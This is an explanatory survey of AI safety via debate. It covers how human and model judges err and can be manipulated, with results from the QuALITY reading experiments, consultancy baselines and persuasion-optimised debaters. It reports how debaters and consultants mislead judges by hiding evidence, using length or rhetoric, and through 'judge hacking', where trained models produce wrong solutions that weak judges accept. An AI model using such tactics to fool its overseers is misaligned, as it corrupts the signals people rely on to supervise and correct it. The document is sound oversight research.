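# Imperfect and manipulable human judges in AI debate

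## How debate depends on its human judge

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot answer, or even check, by themselves. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner. The method is part of scalable oversight, the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. Training an AI system on human approval is unreliable for questions people cannot check, because a person who cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible but wrong one will approve of both. Debate adds a second system, which wins by showing the judge where the first went wrong.

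*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the method as a game. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge then reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so a debater has nothing to gain by letting an opponent's false claim stand.

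"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater answers Alaska, the other Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali because it is warmer. The first debater points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. This exchange covers one line of argument and ignores almost everything else about Alaska and Bali. But if both debaters are good at picking their strongest points, the line they chose is evidence about the lines they left out.

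The verdict is mainly a training signal. Developers would have a model debate itself many times, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself, and adjust it towards whatever the judge rewarded. Once trained, the model can answer questions without a debate. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also suggested training a second model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Either way, the debaters learn to exploit any mistake that judges make repeatedly.

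Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent with every fact the opponent might raise, while the opponent needs to expose only one flaw. If the premise holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treated the premise as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others. In their design, both debaters may give the same answer, so neither is forced to lie. Most later experiments require one debater to defend a wrong answer so that researchers can count how often the honest one wins.

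### From an error-free judge to real people

The theoretical support for the premise comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory a computer needs to solve a problem. Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a fast algorithm H that reads a statement and outputs true or false. If a single system proposes a solution x to a question q, H can settle the problems in the class NP, those whose solutions are quick to check. If an opponent then replies with y, the answer is true when ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that for some x, H outputs true for every y. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every". If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with perfect play can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be far larger than NP, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory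 and no time limit.

For example, Alice might state how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and for numbers of up to 100 digits they reach a single number after about 330 halvings. The judge could never have done the count, but only has to add, subtract and check whether one number is prime.

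The dispute therefore depends on that last test. Suppose the judge mistakes one particular composite number for a prime. Alice decides which half of each range carries her false count, so she can lead the dispute to that number and win with a lie. The theorem rules this out by assuming, as Irving and colleagues acknowledged, that judges are limited but make no errors. Later formal work relaxes this assumption. For example, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) states its guarantees in terms of how often a human carries out a check incorrectly.

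In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues already worried about relying on human judges. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether its conclusion fits what they already think. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The researchers suspected that above some threshold of judging ability, only the models' capacity limits what debate can do, but they did not know whether people are above that threshold. Their suggested remedies included majority votes, selecting or training better judges, and avoiding questions that people judge badly.

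Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, turned this doubt into a research programme. On their account, debate amplifies a judge's good or bad tendencies. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when someone points out the bias can reach better answers than they would alone, but one who accepts whatever reinforces the bias will reward debaters for supplying more of it, which makes the answers worse. Machine learning research cannot settle which of these describes real people. Because language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, Irving and Askell proposed starting with people as both debaters and judges.

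Irving and Askell wanted such experiments to test whether, for a given task and judge, the *winning* strategy is honest. This is hard to establish because honest debaters might beat a random set of opponents only because those opponents haven't practised lying, and a trained AI system would not have that handicap. Irving and Askell listed conditions for a fair test. The experimenters must know the true answer, the false one must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge. The judge must be able to check some facts, but a full proof must not fit within the length of the debate. The liar's tone of voice or slower replies should not reveal the lie.

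Their own informal trials showed how easily a judge can err for reasons unrelated to deception. In one debate on theoretical computer science, the judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so the mistake went uncorrected. In the next debate, on how fast quantum computers can solve a class of logic problems, they let a judge ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw the result identified the honest side. Two anecdotes are weak evidence, but they suggest that some judging errors are caused by the debate format and can be prevented by changing it.

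### What to compare debate with, and how to score the judge

A judge who picks the right answer after a debate might have known it beforehand, so experiments need a baseline. The simplest is to have the judge answer without help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) use a naive judge, who sees only the question and the candidate answers, and an expert judge, who also has the full source text that the debaters are arguing about. The gap in accuracy between the two is how much room debate has to improve on the naive judge. The unaided answer matters even more when judges are people with opinions of their own, because accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret without knowing what the judge believed before it, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) points out.

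Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced the other standard comparison, consultancy, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The judge talks to a single consultant, whom the experimenters have assigned one of two answers to defend, the right one half the time. The judge can ask questions but has no second expert to contradict the first. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst-case version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human ratings of its outputs. If raters cannot tell true from false, RLHF teaches a model to sound truthful even when it is wrong, which is what a consultant assigned the wrong answer is told to do. The researchers doubled the consultant's length limits so that a judge would have as much to read per round as in a debate.

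Judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the known correct answer, is the usual outcome measure. A correct verdict counts the same whether the judge was 51% or 99% sure. Calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, so a well-calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. Michael and colleagues measured it with the expected calibration error, sorting judgments into bins ten percentage points wide and comparing the confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. They also scored judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the correct answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Before that penalty, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores −3.3. Over many debates, a judge scores best under this rule by reporting exactly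 what they believe.

The judge's calibration matters for training because the debaters' reward can depend on the judge's confidence. In a talk titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Anthropic described debaters whose reward follows the judge's stated probability, so that 75% confidence in answer A gives debater A a small reward and debater B a small penalty. He was content for many debates to end at 50-50, provided that the confident verdicts were right.

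Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy at all to compare oversight methods. If an AI system picked an answer and the judge always believed it, the judge would score very well without providing any oversight, because current models mostly choose the correct answer when free to choose. Consultancy is a weak baseline for a different reason. If debate beats it, that shows that judges do better when they hear both sides than when they hear only the wrong side half the time, which few people would have doubted.

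The agent score difference measures how much a debater gains by telling the truth. It requires running a protocol twice on the same question, once with the system arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. Each time, the judge reports a probability for the answer that the system defended. The difference is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second. If the judge gives the truthful system 0.8 and the lying one 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. These two probabilities add up to more than one because they come from separate conversations, and a gullible judge can believe opposite things in each. A judge who always trusts the system gives a probability of 1 both times, so the difference is zero.

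Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems with a small language model, GPT-4o mini, as judge. In a version based on squared errors instead of logarithms, the four forms of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge working alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Beating consultancy was therefore very easy in this setting, and debate's lead over the judge working alone was modest. The experiment was small and had no human judges, and the models that lied had been told to do so.

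The objection weakens existing results on debate less than it may seem to. When two copies of the same model argue simultaneously, swapping which copy defends the truth leaves the transcript unchanged, so the agent score difference measures judge accuracy. Accuracy figures for such debates can stand, but debate's margin over consultancy needs caution, particularly for anyone who wants to train on the verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares debate, consultancy and plain inspection of the answer as sources of reward labels for training.

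### Random error, systematic error and manipulability

Accuracy also doesn't show why a judge reached a wrong verdict, and some reasons do far more harm in training than others. In a hypothetical example, two debaters argue a question many times, one always honest and the other always lying, and an attentive judge picks the honest side in 70% of the debates.

Suppose first that the judge makes random errors, perhaps from tiredness, and enters the opposite of the intended verdict with probability e, regardless of what the debaters say. The honest side then wins if the judge favours it and makes no error, which has probability (1 − e)p, or if the judge favours the liar and makes an error, which has probability e(1 − p). Its total probability of winning is e + (1 − 2e)p. With p = 0.70 and e = 0.2, the honest win rate drops from 0.70 to 0.62.

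If random error flips a fraction e of the verdicts, the honest side keeps its advantage as long as e is below one half, but detecting that advantage takes more verdicts. The honest side's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, and the number of verdicts needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size. The number needed therefore rises by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 2.8 when e is 0.2. More judging can compensate for this kind of error. At that error rate, a 70% win rate falls to 62%, and the number of verdicts needed to put it two standard errors away from chance rises from about 25 to about 70.

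If most people hold a false belief about a question, the honest side might win only 40% of the time, however well it argues. Because this error is systematic, adding more verdicts makes the result worse. A majority of 25 independent verdicts would find the truth about 89% of the time if the honest side's win rate were 0.62, but only about 15% of the time if it were 0.40. Training on such questions consistently teaches a model that the false answer is better. One of Bowman's main doubts about debate was that people may keep a high error rate on some topics or kinds of argument, however often someone corrects them. He knew of little evidence on how common such blind spots are.

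The only experiment in the 2018 paper shows how debaters find errors of this sort. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge. It saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, while the debaters saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9%. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered over many digits, but in debate the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 4 as a 9. This was probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater could not show the dark spot that would have ruled out an 8.

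Manipulability is the degree to which a debater can move the verdict by means unrelated to which answer is correct. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tests four possible means: anchoring on an early claim, length, logical fallacies and professional jargon. The effect of such a device on incentives is easier to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the win rate. An honest win rate of 0.70 has log-odds of 0.85. If a rhetorical device adds 1.2 to its user's log-odds and only the liar uses it, the honest side falls to 0.85 − 1.2 = −0.35, a win rate of about 0.41. Khan and colleagues rate debaters' persuasiveness with the Elo system from chess, which is also based on log-odds, and an advantage of 1.2 would be about 208 Elo points.

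The honest side's win rate in the four possible cases is as follows.

| | Liar argues plainly | Liar uses the device |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest side argues plainly** | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| **Honest side uses the device** | 0.89 | 0.70 |

If both debaters use the device, its effects cancel out and the honest side is back at 0.70. Judge accuracy is then the same as if neither had used it. Yet each debater does better with the device whatever the other does, so training pushes both towards rhetoric. A model trained this way may keep using the device when it answers a question alone, with no opponent to cancel the effect.

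The cancellation also assumes that the device is equally available to both sides, an assumption that easily fails when the debaters have different roles. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind encountered this problem when they trained a model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. When the judge saw only the solution, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers began to fall, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. This is judge hacking, the learned exploitation of a judge's systematic errors. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts informative for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key.

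That result depended on a limit to how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without one, the critiques grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped the critic from winning this way, but sometimes left it too little room to explain a real mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge is probably the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. Their judge was a language model. A human judge may have other weaknesses, but training would push the players to exploit those too.

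## People debating a text the judge cannot read

Questions about a long story are an easy way to meet the conditions that Irving and Askell set for a fair test of debate. The debaters read the story, while the judge either skims it or never sees it. Researchers at New York University ran three early experiments of this kind in 2022 and 2023. People wrote every argument in the two 2022 experiments and most of those in the 2023 one, when language models still argued much worse than skilled people.

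All three took their questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Most of the texts are mid-twentieth-century science fiction stories. Writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Five other people then had 45 seconds per question, enough to skim the text or search it for a phrase. The questions that most of them got wrong make up the hard half of the dataset. Readers with unlimited time, voting in groups of three, agreed with the official answer on 93.5% of a sample of questions and on 89.1% of the hard ones, so even a judge who had read the whole story would miss some.

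### Judges who could skim the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) reduced each question to two options, the right answer and a tempting wrong one. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for the options the researchers assigned them. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations from the story. Each time a judge chose the option a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Writers did not reply to each other's arguments.

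The judges were 194 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each question, they had 90 seconds with the full story, either alone, with quotations for both answers, or with both quotations and arguments. Accuracy varied a little with how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. It was 63% to 70% with the story alone and 72% to 74% with quotations. Adding arguments to the quotations did not improve accuracy further, as judges who had both were right 68% to 72% of the time.

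More time would probably not have changed this, since pilot judges did about equally well with 60, 90 or 120 seconds. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they ignored the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. There was also a small sign that judges could be manipulated, as workers were about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for every ten extra words in its argument. Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long, so this preference did not favour either side overall.

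Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might help only if the debaters answered each other, so for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) they hired ten writers to rebut the existing arguments. They also chose their judges more carefully, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers after a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes with the story for each judgment and could abstain. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. For comparison, they judged other questions with the same kinds of quotations but no arguments. Partway through, the researchers changed the bonuses, raising the confidence at which answering paid better than abstaining from 60% to 75%.

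The final verdicts were as follows.

| Bonus scheme | What the judge saw besides the story | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain below 60% | Quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Abstain below 60% | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Abstain below 75% | Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

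Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The experiment had so few judges that it could have missed a small benefit, but under the original bonuses the estimated effects were slightly negative.

Poor writing does not seem to be the reason. Members of the research team read a sample of the arguments and rebuttals and gave every type an average of more than 7 out of 10. They found that at least 85% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the opposing argument. They noticed, however, that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were partly a matter of interpretation. A good writer could make a reasonable case for the wrong answer to these questions, which would limit any form of debate.

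### Judges who never saw the story

Michael and colleagues let judges see only what the debaters wrote and the excerpts they quoted from the story. The debating software highlighted verified quotations, so a debater could omit a damaging passage but could not pass off an invented one as verified. The researchers used only hard questions about science fiction stories and dropped any that a sentence or two of the text would settle. Judges could rarely guess the answers, and in 91% of debates their opening estimate was between 45% and 55%.

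Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The judge began by stating a probability for each answer, and the two debaters wrote their opening speeches at the same time. After that the judge and the debaters took turns. Speeches were limited to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be verified quotation. The judge could ask questions, request particular passages and tell the debaters what still needed proof. The debaters saw the judge's updated probabilities after every round, so they knew which points had failed to convince. The software showed the judge both speeches together so that a liar's slower writing would not give them away.

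The judge decided when to stop the debate. Every extra round took 0.05 off their score, so a judge who was 90% sure would still gain from another round if it brought them to 92%. A debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. Judges' hourly pay did not depend on their scores, but the researchers ranked everyone on leaderboards.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
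|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| Average share of the story quoted | 3.5% | 5.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Judge's average score | −0.89 | −1.24 |

The ten-point difference in accuracy is barely statistically significant, both before (p = 0.04) and after adjusting for which judges took part in which sessions. A rough 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

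Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% as long as consultancies, measuring length in rounds. Each debate round contained more text, so judges read only about a tenth less. Debate had a larger advantage in the judges' scores. After four rounds of questioning, the average consultancy judge scored below the −1 that an immediate 50-50 answer would have earned, because of confident mistakes and the penalty for extra rounds.

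Judges were better calibrated in debate but still overconfident when they were most certain. Those who were at least 95% sure after a debate were right 88% of the time. If developers base rewards on the judge's stated probability, these confident mistakes influence the model's training the most.

In consultancy, judges accepted the wrong answer in 40% of the sessions where the consultant defended it. The researchers published two transcripts on the same question that show how this could happen. In the story, a Russian spy called Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants them as scapegoats for his own plan, and the wrong one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening speeches in the debate, the judge gave the wrong answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice in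 a stolen car, and pointed out that the opponent's evidence came from earlier in the story. After three rounds, the judge gave the right answer a 99% probability.

The consultant defended the wrong answer and kept returning to a line in which Pashkov favours "any disturbance close to the United States". When the judge asked what the other side might say, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were arrested but left out the planted invoice. The judge stopped after 11 speeches, suspecting that the consultant was hiding evidence, but still gave the wrong answer a 60% probability.

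### Why the judges made mistakes

Michael and colleagues read every human debate and consultancy that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debate and 25 in consultancy. One verdict could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Debate (24 errors) | Consultancy (25 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 (52%) |
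| Honest side did not use important evidence | 11 (46%) | 5 (20%) |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 (38%) | 5 (20%) |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 7 (29%) | 6 (24%) |
| Judge stopped after one round | 6 (25%) | 2 (8%) |
| Judge misread the question | 4 (17%) | 1 (4%) |
| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Rhetoric or style swayed the judge | 2 (8%) | 2 (8%) |

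Hidden evidence accounts for the whole advantage of debate. If the 13 consultancy judges who never got the key evidence had answered correctly, consultancy accuracy would have been about 88%, slightly above debate. A persistent judge could sometimes get the evidence. In one session, the judge kept asking for the text between two quotations until, after nine speeches, the consultant had to reveal a sentence that undermined the answer they were defending. Michael and colleagues call this success untypical.

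Careless mistakes made up a larger share of judges' errors in debate than in consultancy, mostly because debate produced fewer errors per session. Judges missed a clear argument in 5% to 6% of sessions in both settings (9 of 154 debates and 5 of 96 consultancies). Misreading the question and stopping after one round were somewhat more common in debate, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion.

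Stopping early does more damage in a debate because neither side has had a chance to answer the other. In one example, the judge found the honest debater's opening weak, assumed that there was "likely to be no follow up", and ended the debate with 70% on the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round after the opening speeches and after any change of mind. More training or several judges could also fix inattention in principle. False intuitions are harder to fix because they are systematic errors.

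Michael and colleagues were encouraged that honest debaters had failed to use important evidence in 46% of the debate errors, because more skilled debaters should make this mistake less often. But, as the researchers acknowledge, dishonest debaters would become more skilled too. The study's data cannot show which side would gain more.

The researchers labelled only wrong verdicts, so the analysis also leaves out judges who were right for bad reasons. Training on the verdict from one such debate would have rewarded the correct answer by luck. The judge ended with 99% on that answer after complaining that the debate had taken too long and that the debater defending the wrong answer used annoying emojis.

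### Why only one design showed a benefit

The number of turns probably explains little of the difference between the experiments' results. Debates in the 2023 experiment averaged 2.7 rounds, not many more than the two rounds that had failed to help in 2022. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), a study led by Samuel Arnesen with language models as debaters and judges, found about the same accuracy on QuALITY questions after one turn as after two. Michael and colleagues think the possibility of another round is what matters, because a debater who might have to defend a claim has a reason not to invent it. None of the experiments tested this separately.

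Access to the story is a stronger explanation. In the two-turn study, judges who saw no arguments were already right on 81% of the questions they chose to answer. Even readers with unlimited time miss some questions, so there was little room for improvement. The judges could also ignore the writers and search the text. In the 2023 experiment, judges had a 50% chance of guessing correctly before the debate and could learn about the story only through the debaters.

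The experiments also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with quotations chosen by both sides, without the arguments. Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, in which the judge gets evidence from one side only. The results are therefore compatible. Evidence selected by two opponents may help a judge, while their arguments about it add little. To test this, researchers would have to hide the story and show some judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, which none of the three experiments did.

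Arnesen's study included a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge reads two separate consultancies, one for each answer. On hard questions, accuracy was 56.7% with one consultant, 62.0% with double consultancy and 65.7% with debate. On easier ones, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Hearing from both sides accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage on the easier questions and more than half of it on the hard ones. A language model judged these debates, and people may respond to rebuttals differently. Still, the result suggests that the ten-point advantage in the human experiment may not come entirely from debaters exposing each other's lies.

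The judge's questions may also have helped. In pilot debates where the judge could not speak, Michael and colleagues found that basic misunderstandings went uncorrected and that honest debaters agreed to stop too soon because they overestimated how clear their case was. They did not measure the effect of the questions. Picking better judges does not seem to be enough, since the two-turn study did that and still found no benefit.

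### What practised people leave untested

The judges in the 2023 experiment had far more preparation than a crowd worker would. They learned the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong. They also took turns as debaters, so they knew from experience how people defend a false answer. Over time, without being told to, they developed shared habits such as voting against anyone caught in an obvious lie. That habit backfired in one debate. The debater defending the correct answer lied about who had killed a character, the opponent exposed the lie, and the judge put 99% on the wrong answer.

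Skill varied widely even in this small group. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of human debates, and the top two, who both co-wrote the study, were right in all 36 they judged. The 84% average is therefore weak evidence of how newcomers would do, and the experiment had no untrained group for comparison. The crowd workers of 2022 are not a substitute for one, because they had access to the story and could not question anyone.

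It is also uncertain whether results from human debaters apply to AI debaters. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued in place of people, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which was not a significant difference. Michael and colleagues attribute this to weak arguments and poor use of quotations, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. A more serious limitation, which Irving and Askell warned about, is that people have had little practice at lying. Each participant argued in only about 16 of the human debates on average. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest strategies their participants did not find, or gave up on too early, might defeat debate.

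Judges in these experiments also had to pick the option that the question writer had marked as correct, which was not always the true one. In a debate about two doctors' specialties, one debater admitted in the opening speech that both options were wrong and then argued about what the question writer must have been thinking. Some judges reasoned in the same way, asking which option looked more like an invented distractor, but this approach isn't available outside an experiment, where there is no question writer.

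In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called the result evidence for using debate once models argue well enough, but cautioned that it came from a single domain. Hiding a text from the judge also means the judge gets verified quotations, which many real disputes lack. And it gives the debaters more facts than the judge without making them better at reasoning, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* drops the hidden text and has non-experts judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which is more capable than they are in the subjects under debate.

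## AI debaters selected or trained to persuade

The human debaters in the New York University experiment took part in about 16 debates each, too few to find every way of misleading a judge. AI debaters have no such limit. Developers can have a model write many versions of an argument and keep the one a judge likes best, or train it over thousands of debates to write such arguments. Both methods reward persuasiveness alone, so they make judges more accurate only if being more persuasive helps true answers more than false ones.

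### Picking the most persuasive argument

In 2024, Khan and colleagues tested this with language models including GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. As in the 2023 experiment, the judge could not see the story, software verified the quotations, and consultants could write twice as much as each debater. The researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations and used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly. Two copies of a model argued for three rounds in speeches of up to 150 words.

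Two methods made the debaters more persuasive. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N versions of an argument, and a second model, which stands in for the judge and cannot see the story, picks the most convincing one. In critique and refinement, another model writes several criticisms of a draft, the stand-in judge picks the most helpful, and the debater revises the draft. Neither method uses the correct answer. Best-of-N worked better for the same amount of computation, and GPT-4-Turbo gained nothing from more than 16 versions.

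To rate persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues entered 20 debaters in a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Opponents swapped sides on each question, because some answers are easier to defend than others. They used the win rates to calculate each debater's Elo rating, E. Debater 1 beats debater 2 with probability 1/(1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a debater with a 200-point lead wins about 76% of the time.

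Each debater also had one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, judge accuracy depends only on the difference between these two ratings. If selection adds 100 points to both, accuracy stays the same. If the correct-answer rating starts 50 points higher, and selection adds 150 points to it and 50 to the other, the gap grows to 150 points and accuracy rises from 57% to 70%.

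In the experiments, models were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the debaters with the highest overall ratings. On a separate set of questions, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. A language model judge was 76% accurate when GPT-4-Turbo chose the best of 16 arguments, compared with 92.5% when the judge could read the story itself.

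### How people judged the same debates

Khan and colleagues then ran a study that took human judges over a thousand hours. They recruited 30 people through an annotation company and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The researchers did not use the correct answers for this selection, since a developer overseeing a more capable system would not have them. After five weeks of practice, each judge received 47 questions in a final test without feedback, which produced 953 verdicts in total.

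| What the judge had | Human judges | Language model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answers only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Judges were more accurate in debate than in consultancy, whether they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) or could ask questions after each round (p = 0.048). Being able to ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debate. This surprised Khan and colleagues, and it weakens the suggestion from the 2023 pilots that questions prevent many mistakes.

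Judges were also slightly underconfident after debates, whereas those in the 2023 experiment were overconfident when they were most certain. Discarding every verdict given with less than 75% confidence on a finished transcript would leave 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those.

Human judges had reached 78% accuracy with GPT-4 debaters in 2023. Better debaters probably explain part of the improvement on that figure, but Khan and colleagues also removed ambiguous questions. The 953 verdicts in the final test covered only 47 questions, so the result is less certain than the number of verdicts would suggest. More importantly, every human judge saw debaters at the same level of persuasiveness, with each argument chosen as the best of 16, so the finding that more persuasive debaters improve accuracy comes entirely from language model judges.

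### Why more persuasive consultants made judges worse

In consultancy, the same selection lowered the accuracy of language model judges. Khan and colleagues suggest this happened because developers had already trained the models on human ratings, which left them good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones. Selection would then have had more room to improve the arguments for wrong answers, including by finding deceptive ones. The judge could not know whether a consultant was arguing for the correct answer or a wrong one.

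Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. Suppose a consultant persuades the judge in 90% of sessions. Even if it always wins when defending the correct answer, it must win 80% of the time when defending the wrong one, so the judge is right in at most 60% of sessions. More generally, if a consultant's overall win rate w is above one half, judge accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w. If the consultant always wins, the judge is right 50% of the time. Debate has no such limit, because every win for one debater is a loss for the other.

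The decline therefore depends on how easily the judge agrees with the consultant. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael point out that the GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. Human judges, who were harder to convince, were 78% accurate, so by the same arithmetic consultants can have won at most 72% of their sessions with them.

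This explains why consultancy gets worse, but not why debate gets better, which may be due to verified quotations. Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with language model judges that saw only arguments, only quotations, or both. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone and highest with quotations alone, so adding arguments to the quotations helped the debater defending the wrong answer. The story usually contains more support for the correct answer, so the debater defending it has better passages to quote, while the opponent gains more from writing freely.

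More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations. Selecting for persuasion on these questions therefore also selected for the use of evidence, which would favour the truth. Khan and colleagues expect their results to hold only where debaters can give the judge such evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is correct, and a judge who cannot read the original could not detect the invention.

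### How training differs from selection

Best-of-N can only pick from arguments a model would already write. If a model would use some trick once in 10,000 arguments, the trick appears in fewer than two of every 1,000 batches of 16. Training, however, changes the model itself. When a trick wins, the model becomes more likely to use it again, so a very rare trick may become common.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model on a fifth of their mathematics problems and saw signs that its ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one.

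Selection alone can be enough to exploit a judge. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), researchers had newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempt 28 problems in programming, formal proof and visual puzzles, and had weaker language models judge the solutions. Choosing the solutions the judges scored highest raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on the programming problems. Accuracy on the programming problems improved when a critic argued against each solution before it was scored. Adding a reply to the critic raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

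Arcadia Alignment also tried selecting the most damaging critiques, but this made no clear difference compared with using whatever the critic wrote first. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but much of debate's benefit may come from having any critic at all rather than from pressure on the critic to win.

### Training debaters on stories

Arnesen and colleagues trained both debaters and consultants on questions about stories hidden from the judge. The debater was a small Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, which they first trained to imitate existing debates. The model then wrote two speeches at each turn, and the researchers estimated how confident the judge would be in the debater's answer at the end of the debate after each one. They adjusted the model towards the speech with the higher estimate, more strongly when the difference was large.

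The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, trained on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments. Without this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even though the consultants were right only half the time. The training made the judge more accurate and better calibrated, and made the comparison between debate and consultancy fairer.

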